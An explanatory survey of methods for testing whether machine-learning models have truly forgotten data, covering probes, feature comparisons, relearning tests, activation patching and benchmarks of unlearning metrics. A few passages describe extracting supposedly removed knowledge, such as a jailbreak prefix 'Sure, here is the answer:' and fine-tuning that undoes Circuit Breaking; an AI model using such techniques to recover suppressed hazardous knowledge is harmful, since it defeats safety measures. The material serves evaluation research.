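A company that wants to claim its model has forgotten Carmen Montenegro needs to test it with prompts that vary in what they ask and how they ask it. Twenty questions copied from the forget set would only support the claim that the model no longer answers those questions.

The prompts should cover every fact about her that the original model knew, including facts it could have inferred or learned from outside the forget set. Each fact needs prompts in several wordings and in every language the original model could answer in. Some prompts should describe her without naming her, and some should ask about people and books connected with her, so that a judge can check whether the forgotten facts follow from the replies. The company should also ask about other authors, both separately and in the same prompt, to check whether the model still works properly.

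The company needs to give the same prompts to the original model. If the original model couldn't answer a question, a wrong answer after unlearning is no evidence of forgetting. The company also needs to estimate how often a model that never learned the subject would answer correctly. If the company can't retrain a model to measure this, it can estimate it by asking similar questions about invented authors who appear nowhere in the training data.

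The company should sample each prompt many times, with the settings that users will get, and have people check a share of the judge's verdicts. If none of 299 independently sampled replies to a prompt contains a leak, the company can say with 95% confidence that the leak rate for that prompt is below 1%. To make such a claim about a class of prompts, it must draw the prompts at random from that class. Nobody knows how to draw at random from everything a person might ask about Carmen Montenegro, so the company should state which kinds of prompt it tried and limit its claim to those.

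## Can a subject remain in a model whose answers have changed?

Prompt tests cover only a model's outputs, which can change while nearly everything inside the model stays the same. In an image classifier, for example, most of the layers turn a picture into a list of numbers called *features*, and a final layer, the *head*, turns the features into a score for each class. An unlearning method can stop the classifier from answering "aeroplane" by changing only the head, and the other layers then process aeroplanes exactly as before.

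In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed a model's answers without changing its features. They took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, froze everything except the head, and applied standard unlearning methods to make it forget one class. Training the head on random labels reduced accuracy on the forgotten class from 94% to 0%, while accuracy on the other nine classes stayed at 93%. The same method did no better when it could change the whole network.

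Some researchers examine the model's features directly instead of its answers. Others train the unlearned model a little further and measure how quickly the subject comes back. Another method is activation patching, which copies internal activations from one model into another. A result from any of these tests is a sign of incomplete forgetting only if it exceeds the result of the same test on a retrained model, because a network can perform well on a class it has never seen.

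### Linear probes

A *linear probe* is a new head trained on frozen features. The evaluator runs labelled pictures of all the classes, including the forgotten one, through the unlearned model and records the features $\phi(x)$ of each picture $x$. The evaluator then fits a score for each class $k$,

$$s_k(x) = w_k\cdot\phi(x) + b_k,$$

by training only the weights $w_k$ and the constants $b_k$, and tests the result on new pictures. A probe this simple can only separate classes with flat boundaries. If it recognises the forgotten class, the features must already have kept that class apart from the others.

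The table shows the accuracy of Gao and colleagues' probes on pictures from the forgotten classes. Without a probe, the four unlearned models recognised at most 6% of these pictures, and the retrained model recognised none.

| Probe accuracy on forgotten classes | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 75% | 76% | 66% |
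| Retrained model | 77% | 85% | 61% | 30% |
| Random labels | 92% | 79% | 72% | 58% |
| SalUn | 93% | 78% | 73% | 57% |
| SCRUB | 75% | 72% | 67% | 57% |
| NegGrad+ | 67% | 67% | 62% | 55% |

In the first column, the probe recovers almost everything for random labels, but it also gets 77% on the retrained model, which never trained on the forgotten class. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the transferability of learned features, since features that separate cats from lorries also help to separate either of them from something new. Only the 15 points above the retrained model suggest that anything remains of the forgotten class.

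In the second column, the retrained model's features separate the unseen class better than those of every unlearned model, so there is no excess to explain. They also separate it better than the original model's features, which is odd and may be partly due to the probe. When Gao and colleagues gave the retrained model its new head, its accuracy on the 99 retained classes dropped by about two points, or some 190 test pictures. If the probe wrongly assigned many of those pictures to the forgotten class, it chose that class too often, which would also raise its accuracy on the 100 pictures that do belong to it.

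The last column gives the clearest evidence of remaining knowledge. When 20 classes are left out of training, the retrained model's features are much less useful for recognising them, and all four unlearned models score at least 24 points higher.

Gao and colleagues count a lower probe accuracy as better, even when it falls below the retrained model's. They propose a method that ties the head to the average features of each class, so that a model can't forget by changing the head alone. Combined with an existing method, UNSIR, it lowered probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 31%, compared with 77% for the retrained model. This goes further than removing the influence of the training pictures requires, but someone who wants the class to be hard to recover might prefer it to retraining.

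### Comparing features with a retrained model's

A probe tests only whether a flat boundary can pick out a class from the features. A broader test compares all the features with those of a retrained model. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, trained ten ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 without one class to find out how much features vary between seeds. Two networks can store the same information in a different order, so they used *centred kernel alignment* (CKA) instead of comparing the numbers one by one. CKA takes a table for each model of how similar every pair of pictures is, and measures how well the two tables agree. It is 1 when the tables match up to scale.

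On pictures of the forgotten class, CKA between retrained models was mostly between 0.78 and 0.84, which is the seed baseline for features. CKA between the original model and the retrained ones was 0.58. Three unlearning methods, SSD, SCRUB and Amnesiac, brought accuracy on the class to 0% and kept at least 97% on the other classes, but their CKA with the retrained models was 0.60, 0.52 and 0.09 respectively. SSD had hardly moved the features towards those of the retrained models, and SCRUB and Amnesiac had moved them further away. A low CKA can mean that a model still has the original features or that unlearning scrambled them, so it is evidence that the model differs from a retrained one, but not enough alone to show that it still remembers the class.

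Cosma and Finke (2026), in *RULER*, designed measures for single records, such as one person's row in a table of medical data. They trained small networks on ten tabular datasets and made them forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the records. Their main measure, $M_2$, takes the cosine similarity between a record's features in the unlearned model and in the retrained one, and compares the forget set $F$ with the retain set $R$:

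$$M_2 = \operatorname*{mean}_{x\in F}\,\mathrm{sim}(x) \;-\; \operatorname*{median}_{x\in R}\,\mathrm{sim}(x)$$

$M_2$ should be zero if the unlearned model agrees with the retrained one as closely on forgotten records as on retained ones. On average, all four unlearning methods in the main experiment passed the usual output checks, in that a membership attack did little better than chance and the models remained accurate. But $M_2$ was negative for every method and forget-set size, and significantly negative in 10 of the 12 combinations.

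The differences are only 0.0008 to 0.005, and the formula may have produced some of them. Most similarities are close to 1, but a tail of lower ones pulls the mean below the median, so $M_2$ would be slightly negative even if the forgotten records were a random sample of the retained ones. When Cosma and Finke used the mean on both sides, significant results on a simpler test fell from 12 of 12 to 3 of 12, and five of the twelve gaps changed sign. They report that pairs of independently retrained models can reach zero, so the bias isn't inevitable, but the evidence from these datasets is weak.

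They also tested the incompetent-teacher method of Chundawat and colleagues, which trains a model to imitate a random network on the forget set. It too passed the output checks, and $M_2$ was significantly negative at all three sizes. A second measure, $M_4$, requires no retrained model. It takes the similarity between each forgotten record and its nearest retained neighbour in the unlearned model's features, and ranks it among the similarities between retained records and their own nearest retained neighbours. A forgotten record that blends in should rank around the middle, at 0.50. With 1% of the data to forget, the incompetent teacher pushed the forgotten records further from the retained ones than any of the other four methods. Its training loss concerns only the outputs, so it doesn't specify where the features should be.

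$M_4$ also needs a control. On the tabular data, retrained models deviated from 0.50 in much the same way as unlearned ones, so Cosma and Finke attribute those deviations to the data. They found far larger values in a network trained to classify the gender of people in photographs. For the smallest forget set, which contained every photograph of certain people, $M_4$ was 0.94 before any unlearning, which they interpret as memory of those people's identities. But the network had also been trained on the retained people, so the high value may have more to do with who was in the forget set than with memory.

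### Relearning tests

In the nineteenth century the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found that people relearn forgotten material faster than they learned it the first time, an effect he called savings. Relearning tests measure savings in an unlearned model, either as faster recovery or as higher accuracy after a set amount of further training.

*Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026), a study of speech recognition, shows what a good control looks like. The researchers trained models on one language and then switched them to another, to imitate children adopted abroad. After 4,000 updates on French, a model that had started with German predicted German text hardly better than it did when given shuffled audio. But such models relearned their first language 14% faster than models that had never been exposed to it. They also had an advantage over models that had received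 just as much early training in a different but related language, so the benefit didn't come merely from having once learned some other language.

The forgetting here came from ordinary further training, not from an unlearning method. The result is still a warning for anyone probing an unlearned model, because the traces were almost entirely in the first four of the encoder's twelve layers. When Plantinga and colleagues replaced the earliest layers with those of a model without the early exposure, the advantage disappeared. In the previous sections, the measurements by Gao, Yong, Cosma and their colleagues mostly concern the features just before the head, where a trace like this might not show up.

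### Imitating a retrained model

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) give the strongest test of whether comparing outputs is enough. They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. Their retrained model had the same design but was trained only on the English. They then trained the original model to reproduce the retrained model's output probabilities on both languages, until the KL divergence between the two was close to zero. Practical unlearning methods don't come near this match, because they have no retrained model to learn from. The resulting model would score almost perfectly on any comparison of outputs on such text.

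Lee and colleagues then trained both models on Korean for 500 steps. The imitator learned it much faster than the retrained model. They saw the same result with arithmetic, where the models kept addition and subtraction and had to forget multiplication and division.

To check whether imitation itself makes a model quick to learn Korean, they trained a third network, starting from random parameters, to imitate the same outputs. It learned Korean at about the same speed as the retrained model. The two imitating networks had the same teacher but different starting parameters, so the first one's faster relearning must have come from something in the original parameters that matching the outputs didn't erase.

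### How quickly does a retrained model learn the subject?

The retrained model in that experiment learned Korean slowly, but a retrained model can learn its missing subject quickly. Yong and colleagues tested relearning by training CIFAR-10 classifiers on five pictures of the forgotten class. They counted a model as recovered once it recognised at least 90% of test pictures of that class.

| Model | Runs that recovered | Passes needed | Accuracy on other classes at that point |
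|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | not reached | |

Most of the retrained models reached 90% accuracy on a class after seeing five pictures of it. SCRUB got there about ten times as fast, but by then it recognised no other class. Its speed is not evidence that it had retained the class, because a model that gives the same answer to every picture scores 100% on one class without having learned anything about it. The retrained models had partly the same problem, since they had lost much of their accuracy on the other classes.

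SSD and POUR-D (a method designed to change the features as well as the outputs) recovered sooner than any retrained model and kept most of their other knowledge. This is evidence that some of the subject remained, though from only three runs each. Amnesiac, whose features were the least like a retrained model's, never recovered. If distance from a retrained model's features measured how much of the subject remained, Amnesiac should have recovered first.

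Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, tested relearning without any real pictures, retraining only the head on artificial points in feature space. The table gives the average accuracy on the forgotten class after relearning for ResNet-18. Before relearning, every model in the table was below 13%, and the model retrained without the class was at 0%.

| Accuracy after relearning | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
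|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 32.7% | 46.7% | 39.4% |
| Further training on the retain set | 32.0% | 33.5% | 37.8% |
| SCRUB | 33.2% | 75.0% | 35.8% |
| SalUn | 80.9% | 35.7% | 22.8% |
| Random labels | 71.6% | 81.9% | 49.6% |
| Incompetent teacher | 96.2% | 97.1% | 44.2% |

A retrained model can thus come to recognise almost half the pictures of a class without ever having been shown one. Networks tend to give uncertain predictions for pictures of an unfamiliar class, and a new head can use that uncertainty to identify them. After further training on the retain set, the CIFAR-10 model recognises a third of the class. This would suggest that part of the class remained in the model if the first row did not show that a retrained model can do as well.

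With the incompetent teacher, by contrast, the forgotten class comes back almost completely on both CIFAR collections, and the excess over the retrained model is 50 points or more. This happens because the forgotten pictures still form one tight cluster in the model's features, as Dehghani and colleagues' plots show, although the head no longer labels that cluster correctly. ZRF can't detect such a cluster because it depends only on the outputs.

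This table does not support a general conclusion about any method. SalUn is 48 points above the retrained model on CIFAR-10 but below it on the other two datasets, and SCRUB does badly only on CIFAR-100.

For each method, Dehghani and colleagues compute a score from 0 to 1 that combines recovery of the forgotten class with accuracy retained on the other classes, then subtract the retrained model's score for the same class. They say a high score with a difference near zero should not count as evidence of leftover structure. Subtracting the retrained model's score is the right control, but their main table reports only the largest difference over ten classes, and the largest of ten noisy differences will usually be positive. On CIFAR-10, the largest difference for further training on the retain set is +0.18, although its average recovery is slightly below the retrained model's.

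### Why models that agree can part

Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, prove that agreement in outputs can break after a single training step. Let a model's output be $f(x) = W^\top\phi(x)$, where $W$ is the head. One gradient step of size $\eta$ on the head, using example $x_i$, changes the output on any other example $x$ to

$$f^+(x) = f(x) - \eta\,\big(\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x)\big)\,g_i,$$

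where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output on $x_i$. If an unlearned and a retrained model start with the same outputs, $f(x)$ and $g_i$ are the same for both. The only part that can differ is the product $\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x)$, which measures how similar the two examples are in each model's features.

Suppose $x_i$ and $x$ are two forgotten pictures of rockets, and each model gives both a rocket score of 1. The retrained model has features $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ for the pictures, with head $(1,1)$. The unlearned model has features $(1,0)$ and $(0.8,0.6)$, with head $(1,\tfrac13)$. Training the head for one step on the first picture, with $\eta=0.1$ and $g_i=-1$, raises that picture's score to 1.1 in both models. The second picture's score stays at 1 in the retrained model, where the two pictures' features are orthogonal, but rises to 1.08 in the unlearned model, where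 they overlap. Many such effects together could produce the fast relearning in Lee and colleagues' experiment, although they trained all of the models' parameters, not just a head.

Dolgova and colleagues add up the differences over $N$ examples. If $K$ is the table of all the products $\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x_j)$ for a model, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\lVert F^+_{\text{retrained},i}-F^+_{\text{unlearned},i}\rVert^2}{\eta^2\lVert g_i\rVert^2} = \lVert K_{\text{retrained}}-K_{\text{unlearned}}\rVert^2,$$

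where $F^+_i$ contains a model's outputs on all the examples after a step on example $i$. The models stay together after every possible step only if their tables match. A mismatch doesn't imply that the unlearned model remembers more, since the retrained model may be the one whose features help.

### Forgetting that requires learning

Dolgova and colleagues construct a case in which a model has to learn something new to match retraining, although people tend to think of unlearning as taking something away. Each example has a label of $+1$ or $-1$ and two kinds of clue. One is a *shortcut*, a number that always has the same sign as the label. The other is a pair of numbers whose product matches the label in the retain set and has the opposite sign in the forget set.

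If the forget set is 1% of the data, the pair is scaled so that its product has size 0.01 in the retain set and 0.99 in the forget set. The retained examples then contribute $0.99\times0.01$ to the average relation between product and label, and the forgotten ones contribute $-0.01\times0.99$. These cancel exactly, so the original model learns only the shortcut. Without the forget set, the retained contribution is no longer cancelled, and the retrained model learns the product. In the simple network used for the analysis, the weights for the product grow in proportion to their own size and eventually outgrow the weight on the shortcut, so the retrained model relies on a feature that the original model never had.

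The argument works however small the forget set is, but "eventually" can be a very long time. While the shortcut still dominates, the product's contribution to the output grows roughly as $t^{2\varepsilon/c^2}$, where $t$ is training time, $\varepsilon$ is the share of data to forget and $c$ is the size of the shortcut. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $c=1$, increasing that contribution tenfold would take about $10^{50}$ times as much training. The construction therefore proves that such cases are possible, but gives little evidence of how often deleting 1% of a real dataset would have this effect.

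In the constructed case, unlearning by training on random labels never removes the shortcut, even with unlimited time and additional training on the retain set. Gradient ascent reaches the retrained model's balance of features, but it can take nearly as long as retraining.

For a more realistic test, the researchers removed 20 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 from a small vision transformer. They froze the features of the original, retrained and unlearned models and trained a new head on each to recognise 102 kinds of flower. The middle column below shows how much of the retrained models' features is missing, where 0 means none.

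| Model | Retrained features missing | Accuracy on flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.000 | 90.29% |
| Original | 0.049 | 89.71% |
| Influence unlearning | 0.050 | 89.69% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.144 | 84.44% |
| SalUn | 0.134 | 80.40% |
| Random labels | 0.160 | 75.46% |

Removing a fifth of the data did not lower the retrained model's accuracy on flowers, but the models produced by the eight unlearning methods scored between 75.46% and 89.69%. When Dolgova and colleagues put the missing features back into the SalUn model, it recovered most of its lost accuracy, but adding random features did not have that effect. This suggests that the missing features caused the loss.

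This table is a poor basis for ranking the methods, because a model that had forgotten nothing would also do well. Influence unlearning scores best because it barely changed the original model's features, and its score is within 0.02 points of the original's. Accuracy on flowers measures the damage that unlearning did, and a relearning test is needed to measure what it left behind. Dolgova and colleagues ran one, training new heads on the retain set and half of the forget set. Influence unlearning again behaved much like the original model, which is consistent with its features still making the forgotten classes easy to recover.

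### If users see only the outputs

One objection is that if a company runs the model on its own servers, never changes it again and lets users see only its answers, a trace in the model's features that never affects an answer can't harm anyone. Cosma and Finke concede that their own findings show no exploitable risk for a classifier whose users see only its predictions, and Yong and colleagues agree that output metrics remain useful in such cases. The objection assumes that the company has tested the outputs thoroughly, which is hard.

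Changing only the model's answers stops working once anyone can access its internals. If the company publishes the weights, users can train the model further, and Lee and colleagues' imitator shows that a subject can return this way even if the model's answers were faultless beforehand. The same risk arises if the company keeps the weights but lets customers fine-tune the model, or sells access to its internal features for use in search or other classifiers. The company may also restore the subject by accident when it updates the model. In O'Brien and colleagues' work, training on Wikipedia text undid the effect of Circuit Breaking.

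If the subject is dangerous and the weights are public, matching a model retrained without the subject isn't enough, because the retrained model might itself learn the subject from a handful of examples. The company should care about how much data and training, in absolute terms, it takes to recover the subject.

Lee and colleagues suggest a way to slow recovery. A developer applies an ordinary unlearning method, then damages the parameters with random noise and trains the damaged model to imitate the model as it was before the noise was added. On the Korean and arithmetic tasks, the strongest version of this method resisted relearning as well as a retrained model did, using 60–80% of the computation that retraining takes. On a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, a weaker version made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn but lowered the score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, by about five points.

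## How can the metrics themselves be tested?

The measures in the previous sections often give conflicting results for the same model. Researchers can test a measure on models whose training data they chose, so they know in advance which facts each model has learned. If a measure can't distinguish a model trained on facts about Carmen Montenegro from one that wasn't, it can't show whether another model has forgotten her. This kind of testing is called *meta-evaluation*.

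### Two pools of models

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested 12 metrics on TOFU. They fine-tuned 60 copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, with 20 of TOFU's 200 invented authors as the subject to forget. Each cell below represents ten models that differ in learning rate and length of training.

| Pool with the target facts | Pool without them |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers about all 200 authors | Questions and answers about the other 180 authors only |
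| The same, but with paraphrased answers about the 20 | The same 180, plus wrong answers to the questions about the 20 |
| The same, but with biographies of the 20 | The same 180, plus biographies of real celebrities |

The variants make the test harder because a model trained on wrong answers has still learned the authors' names and the style of the replies. A metric that is sensitive to style will therefore wrongly indicate knowledge.

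*Faithfulness* measures how well a metric separates the two pools. It is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a random model from the pool with the facts scores higher than a random model from the pool without them. Suppose three models with the facts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three without them score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The model with the facts scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. The AUC is 1 for a perfect metric and about 0.5 for one that does no better than chance.

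Dorna and colleagues also pick the cut-off that classifies the most models correctly, counting any model below it as ignorant. In the example, a cut-off of 0.6 classifies five of the six models correctly.

### Does the verdict last?

The pools contain no unlearned models, so Dorna and colleagues also made about 400 with eight unlearning methods. For each metric, they kept the models that had lost at most 20% of their utility and scored below the metric's cut-off. They then changed these models in two ways to see whether the metric still indicated forgetting. They call this *robustness*.

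*Quantisation* stores each weight at lower precision, here 4 bits, to save memory. This adds no information about the authors, so a model that has forgotten them should not start to remember. If unlearning changed the weights only slightly, though, rounding may undo the change. If $m$ is the metric's value before quantisation and $m'$ its value after, with higher values meaning more knowledge, the score is

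$$Q = \min\!\left(\frac{m}{m'},\,1\right).$$

(The published formula has this ratio upside down, which would reward a return of knowledge, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear.)

Relearning does add information, so the comparison here is with a retrained model. Both models get one pass over the forget set, and the score compares how much the metric rises:

$$R = \min\!\left(\frac{\text{rise for the retrained model}}{\text{rise for the unlearned model}},\,1\right).$$

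If the metric rises from 0.2 to 0.4 for the retrained model and from 0.2 to 0.6 for the unlearned one, $R$ is 0.5. The unlearned model regained the material twice as fast, which suggests that it had not fully forgotten the material, despite its low initial score.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness, and robustness is the harmonic mean of $Q$ and $R$. A metric that always gives the same number would be perfectly robust, but its faithfulness would be no better than chance.

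| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantisation | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Word overlap, paraphrased | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Probability of answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
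| Membership attack, ZLib | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Word overlap | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Word overlap, jailbreak prompt | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Membership attack, Min-K | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Membership attack, LOSS | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Membership attack, Min-K++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

*Extraction strength* is the largest share of the correct answer that the model can complete word for word when given the words before it. If a model needs the first eight of the ten words in "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", it scores 0.2. *Exact memorisation* is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the correct text up to that point. The jailbreak prompt starts the model's reply with "Sure, here is the answer:". The four membership attacks differ in how they summarise the probability the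 model assigns to the answer.

The truth ratio, rearranged here so that higher values mean more knowledge, separates the pools best. However, many unlearned models that pass it relearn facts about the authors faster than a retrained model does. The membership attacks are nearly as faithful, but quantisation often reverses their results.

The seven metrics between 0.69 and 0.73 are practically tied. With 30 models in each pool, an AUC of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.03 even if the models are independent. These models aren't independent, because many differ only in learning rate.

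A faithful metric can still rank unlearning methods badly if people assume that lower is always better. Dorna and colleagues combined four of their best metrics into one forgetting score. When they ranked methods by this score and utility alone, gradient difference came first with 0.87. By the same formula, the retrained model would get only about 0.47, because it can still guess parts of many answers. When they also counted how closely each method matched the retrained model on membership attacks, gradient difference came last.

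### Patching one model's activations into another

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, extended this test in May 2026 and added a metric of their own, the *Unlearning Depth Score*. It tests whether the original model can still read a fact from the unlearned model's internal activations:

1. Give the original model a question with its correct answer, and record the log-probability of the answer's key words, such as "historical fiction".
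2. Run the same text through the retrained model. Copy its activations at one layer into the original model, at the positions where the model predicts the key words, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation. Call the drop in average log-probability $d^R_\ell$ for layer $\ell$. A large drop means that the original model carries the fact at that layer and the retrained model doesn't.
3. Do the same with the unlearned model's activations to get $d^U_\ell$. If they still carry the fact, the original model can use it and the drop is small.
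4. Combine the layers where $d^R_\ell$ is above 0.05:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_\ell d^R_\ell \cdot \operatorname{clip}\!\big(d^U_\ell/d^R_\ell,\,0,\,1\big)}{\sum_\ell d^R_\ell},$$

where clip sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The final score is the average over all questions. A score of 0 means that the knowledge is intact, and 1 means that it is as absent as in the retrained model.

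In one example, the key words are "historical fiction", as in the Montenegro question, and the unlearned model was trained by DPO to say that it doesn't know. At layer 13, the retrained model's activations lower the log-probability by 1.30, which cuts the probability per token to 27% of what it was. The unlearned model's activations lower the log-probability by only 0.30, which cuts the probability per token to 74%. The ratio of the second drop to the first is 0.23, and the score over all layers is 0.21, so most of the fact is still in the model, although it has learned to refuse.

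To check the metric, Lee, Kim and Jo applied it to models trained without 10% or 50% of the forget set, which scored 0.15 and 0.50 respectively. This is good evidence that the score tracks the amount of missing knowledge, at least in models that haven't been altered to hide knowledge.

### Twenty metrics and a new formula

The extended test uses the same design, with two pools of 30 models, plus 150 unlearned models from eight methods. It covers the earlier 12 metrics, versions of the four membership attacks adjusted using a retrained model's result, and four metrics that use a model's internals.

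Lee, Kim and Jo also changed the robustness formulas. The earlier ones penalise a metric when knowledge seems to return but not when its value falls for no good reason, for example because quantisation has garbled the model's replies. Their versions penalise both:

$$Q = 1 - \frac{|m'-m|}{|m'|+|m|}, \qquad R = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_U-\Delta_R|}{|\Delta_U|+|\Delta_R|},$$

where $\Delta_U$ and $\Delta_R$ are the changes that relearning causes in the unlearned and retrained models. The table gives eight of the 20 results.

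| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantisation | Relearning | Overall | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 1 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 | 0.902 | 2 |
| Extraction strength | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 | 0.875 | 3 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.817 | 0.984 | 0.605 | 0.782 | 7 |
| Membership attack, LOSS | 0.902 | 0.935 | 0.519 | 0.767 | 11 |
| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 | 0.542 | 16 |
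| Word overlap | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 | 0.456 | 17 |
| CKA | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 | 0.051 | 20 |

The *logit lens* applies the original model's output layer to activations from earlier layers, skipping the layers in between. CKA, the feature comparison that Yong and colleagues used on image classifiers, performed poorly here, which supports the caution that a change in features is weak evidence about knowledge.

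Extraction strength does well in both studies, but the truth ratio drops from third of 12 to sixteenth of 20. Some rankings evidently depend on the robustness formula and on which models the researchers unlearned. For example, the LOSS attack's quantisation score rose from 0.48 to 0.935. The new formula could have raised an average of 0.48 to 0.65 at most, so the rest of the increase must come from the models. Dorna and colleagues tested quantisation only on models unlearned at a low learning rate, because quantisation reverses their unlearning most easily.

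Lee, Kim and Jo designed both the patching score, which won, and the extended test, including the new formulas. The patching score also has an advantage because its reference is a model retrained on the other 180 authors, and ten of the 30 models in the pool without the facts were trained on the same data as that reference. This advantage can't fully explain the result, since the membership attacks did not become more faithful when adjusted by the same reference. But the patching score's lead in faithfulness over the truth ratio is only 0.024, which is within the margin of error for pools this small.

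Clipping also lets a model damaged far beyond the retrained one score 1, so the score can't detect overshooting. The best model from a method called UNDIAL scores 0.87, above the 0.77 cut-off for counting as erased. But on a scale where 1 means that membership attacks work as well as on a retrained model, it scores only 0.09.

Skipping step 2 and averaging the drops from step 3 gives a version of the score that doesn't need a retrained model. Over the 150 unlearned models, this version gave almost the same ranking as the full score (a rank correlation of 0.994). It shows which of two models is closer to forgetting, but no particular value means "forgotten", so it can't be used to decide when to stop unlearning.

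### Models that handle images and text

In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (October 2026) applied the same kind of test to 13 metrics for models that take both pictures and text. They used the model LLaVA-1.5-7B and MLLMU, a benchmark of invented people with portraits.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.910 | 0.993 | 0.950 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | 0.870 | 0.978 | 0.921 |
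| Truth ratio | 0.814 | 0.996 | 0.896 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | 0.991 | 0.804 | 0.888 |
| Fill in the blank | 0.626 | 0.986 | 0.766 |
| Multiple choice | 0.604 | 0.954 | 0.740 |
| Membership attack, Min-K++ | 0.586 | 0.426 | 0.493 |

BLEU, which counts short sequences of words that the reply shares with the correct answer, came first. Word overlap came second, but in the text-only rankings it came eighth of 12 and seventeenth of 20. A metric's place in one ranking is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another kind of model or question.

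The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test behind TOFU's forget quality, which the two text audits left out, separated the pools almost perfectly. Multiple-choice questions separated them poorly, perhaps because a model can pick the right option without having learned about the person.

Chen and colleagues also combined eight metrics into a single forgetting score and used it to compare ten unlearning methods. The original model scored 0.687 and the retrained model 0.696, so the combined score hardly distinguishes a model trained on the material from one that wasn't. Eight of the ten methods scored higher than the retrained model. Combining metrics can evidently hide a difference that some of them measure well on their own.

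### When the experiment is at fault

A sound metric gives meaningless results if something else in the experiment is broken. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, looked for such faults before they scored any unlearning. They worked with three models from the LLaVA family and asked each to forget 100 multiple-choice questions about images while keeping 900 others. They found problems with the data, the scoring and the training code:

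- MMBench, one of their two question sets, has 4,377 entries but only 1,175 different questions, because most appear several times with the options reordered. After a random split, about half the questions to be forgotten also appear in the retain set.
- A lenient scorer accepted any reply that contained the correct letter. When the prompt left out the options, an untrained model got 87% by this rule. It also got 84% when they declared a wrong letter to be the correct one, so the scorer was measuring almost nothing.
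- Two coding errors stopped the model from memorising the forget set, and the training still finished without an error message. One was to train for a single pass. The other was to train the model to predict the question and image as well as the answer.

They also required the original model to beat the retrained one by at least 15 percentage points on the forget set, because otherwise it has too little to forget. MLLMU failed this check under their training recipe, where the original model scored 19% and the retrained one 6%. Chen and colleagues prepared their models differently, so this doesn't invalidate their audit, but it is a reason to check the gap in their models too.

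### Closer in scores, farther inside

After correcting these faults, Khan and colleagues produced 234 unlearned models with six methods at three learning rates. They excluded the 64 that answered fewer than 70% of the retained questions correctly. They then checked whether each of the other 170 was closer to the retrained model than the original model was.

Of the 170, 132 (78%) had moved closer as measured by accuracy on the forget and retain sets, but 159 (94%) had moved farther away as measured by the distance between average activations near the last layer.

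The second result is less damning than it sounds. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a step in a random direction is almost always at right angles to the direction of the target. If the original model is 10 units from the retrained one and unlearning moves it 5 units sideways, the new distance is $\sqrt{10^2+5^2}\approx 11.2$, or 12% more. Khan and colleagues found that the typical unlearned model was 13% to 31% farther from the retrained model than the original was, depending on the setting. So the unlearning methods don't move activations towards those of the retrained model, but the distance doesn't measure how much each model remembers. Khan and colleagues also trained only one retrained model per setting, so there is no seed baseline.

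They also used the unlearned models to test metrics. Among the 170 usable models, those with lower accuracy on the forget set tended to be closer to the retrained model's accuracies (a correlation of 0.47). Among the 64 damaged models, those with lower accuracy on the forget set were farther away, and the correlation was almost perfect. Accuracy on the forget set is one of the two components of this distance, which partly explains why they are related. The success of a membership attack had no reliable relation to the distance.

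### Reordered options

Khan and colleagues found that when LLaVA was trained on each question with the answer options in only one order, it mostly memorised that version. When they rotated the options, the original model's lead over the retrained one shrank from 18 points to between 5 and 7. They therefore trained new models on several orders of each question, then made them unlearn the questions in one order only.

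They took the forget-set questions that a model answered wrongly in the original order and measured what share of these it answered correctly in every reordering they tried. On ScienceQA, the other question set, this share of the wrongly answered questions was 25% for the unlearned models and 6% for the retrained one.

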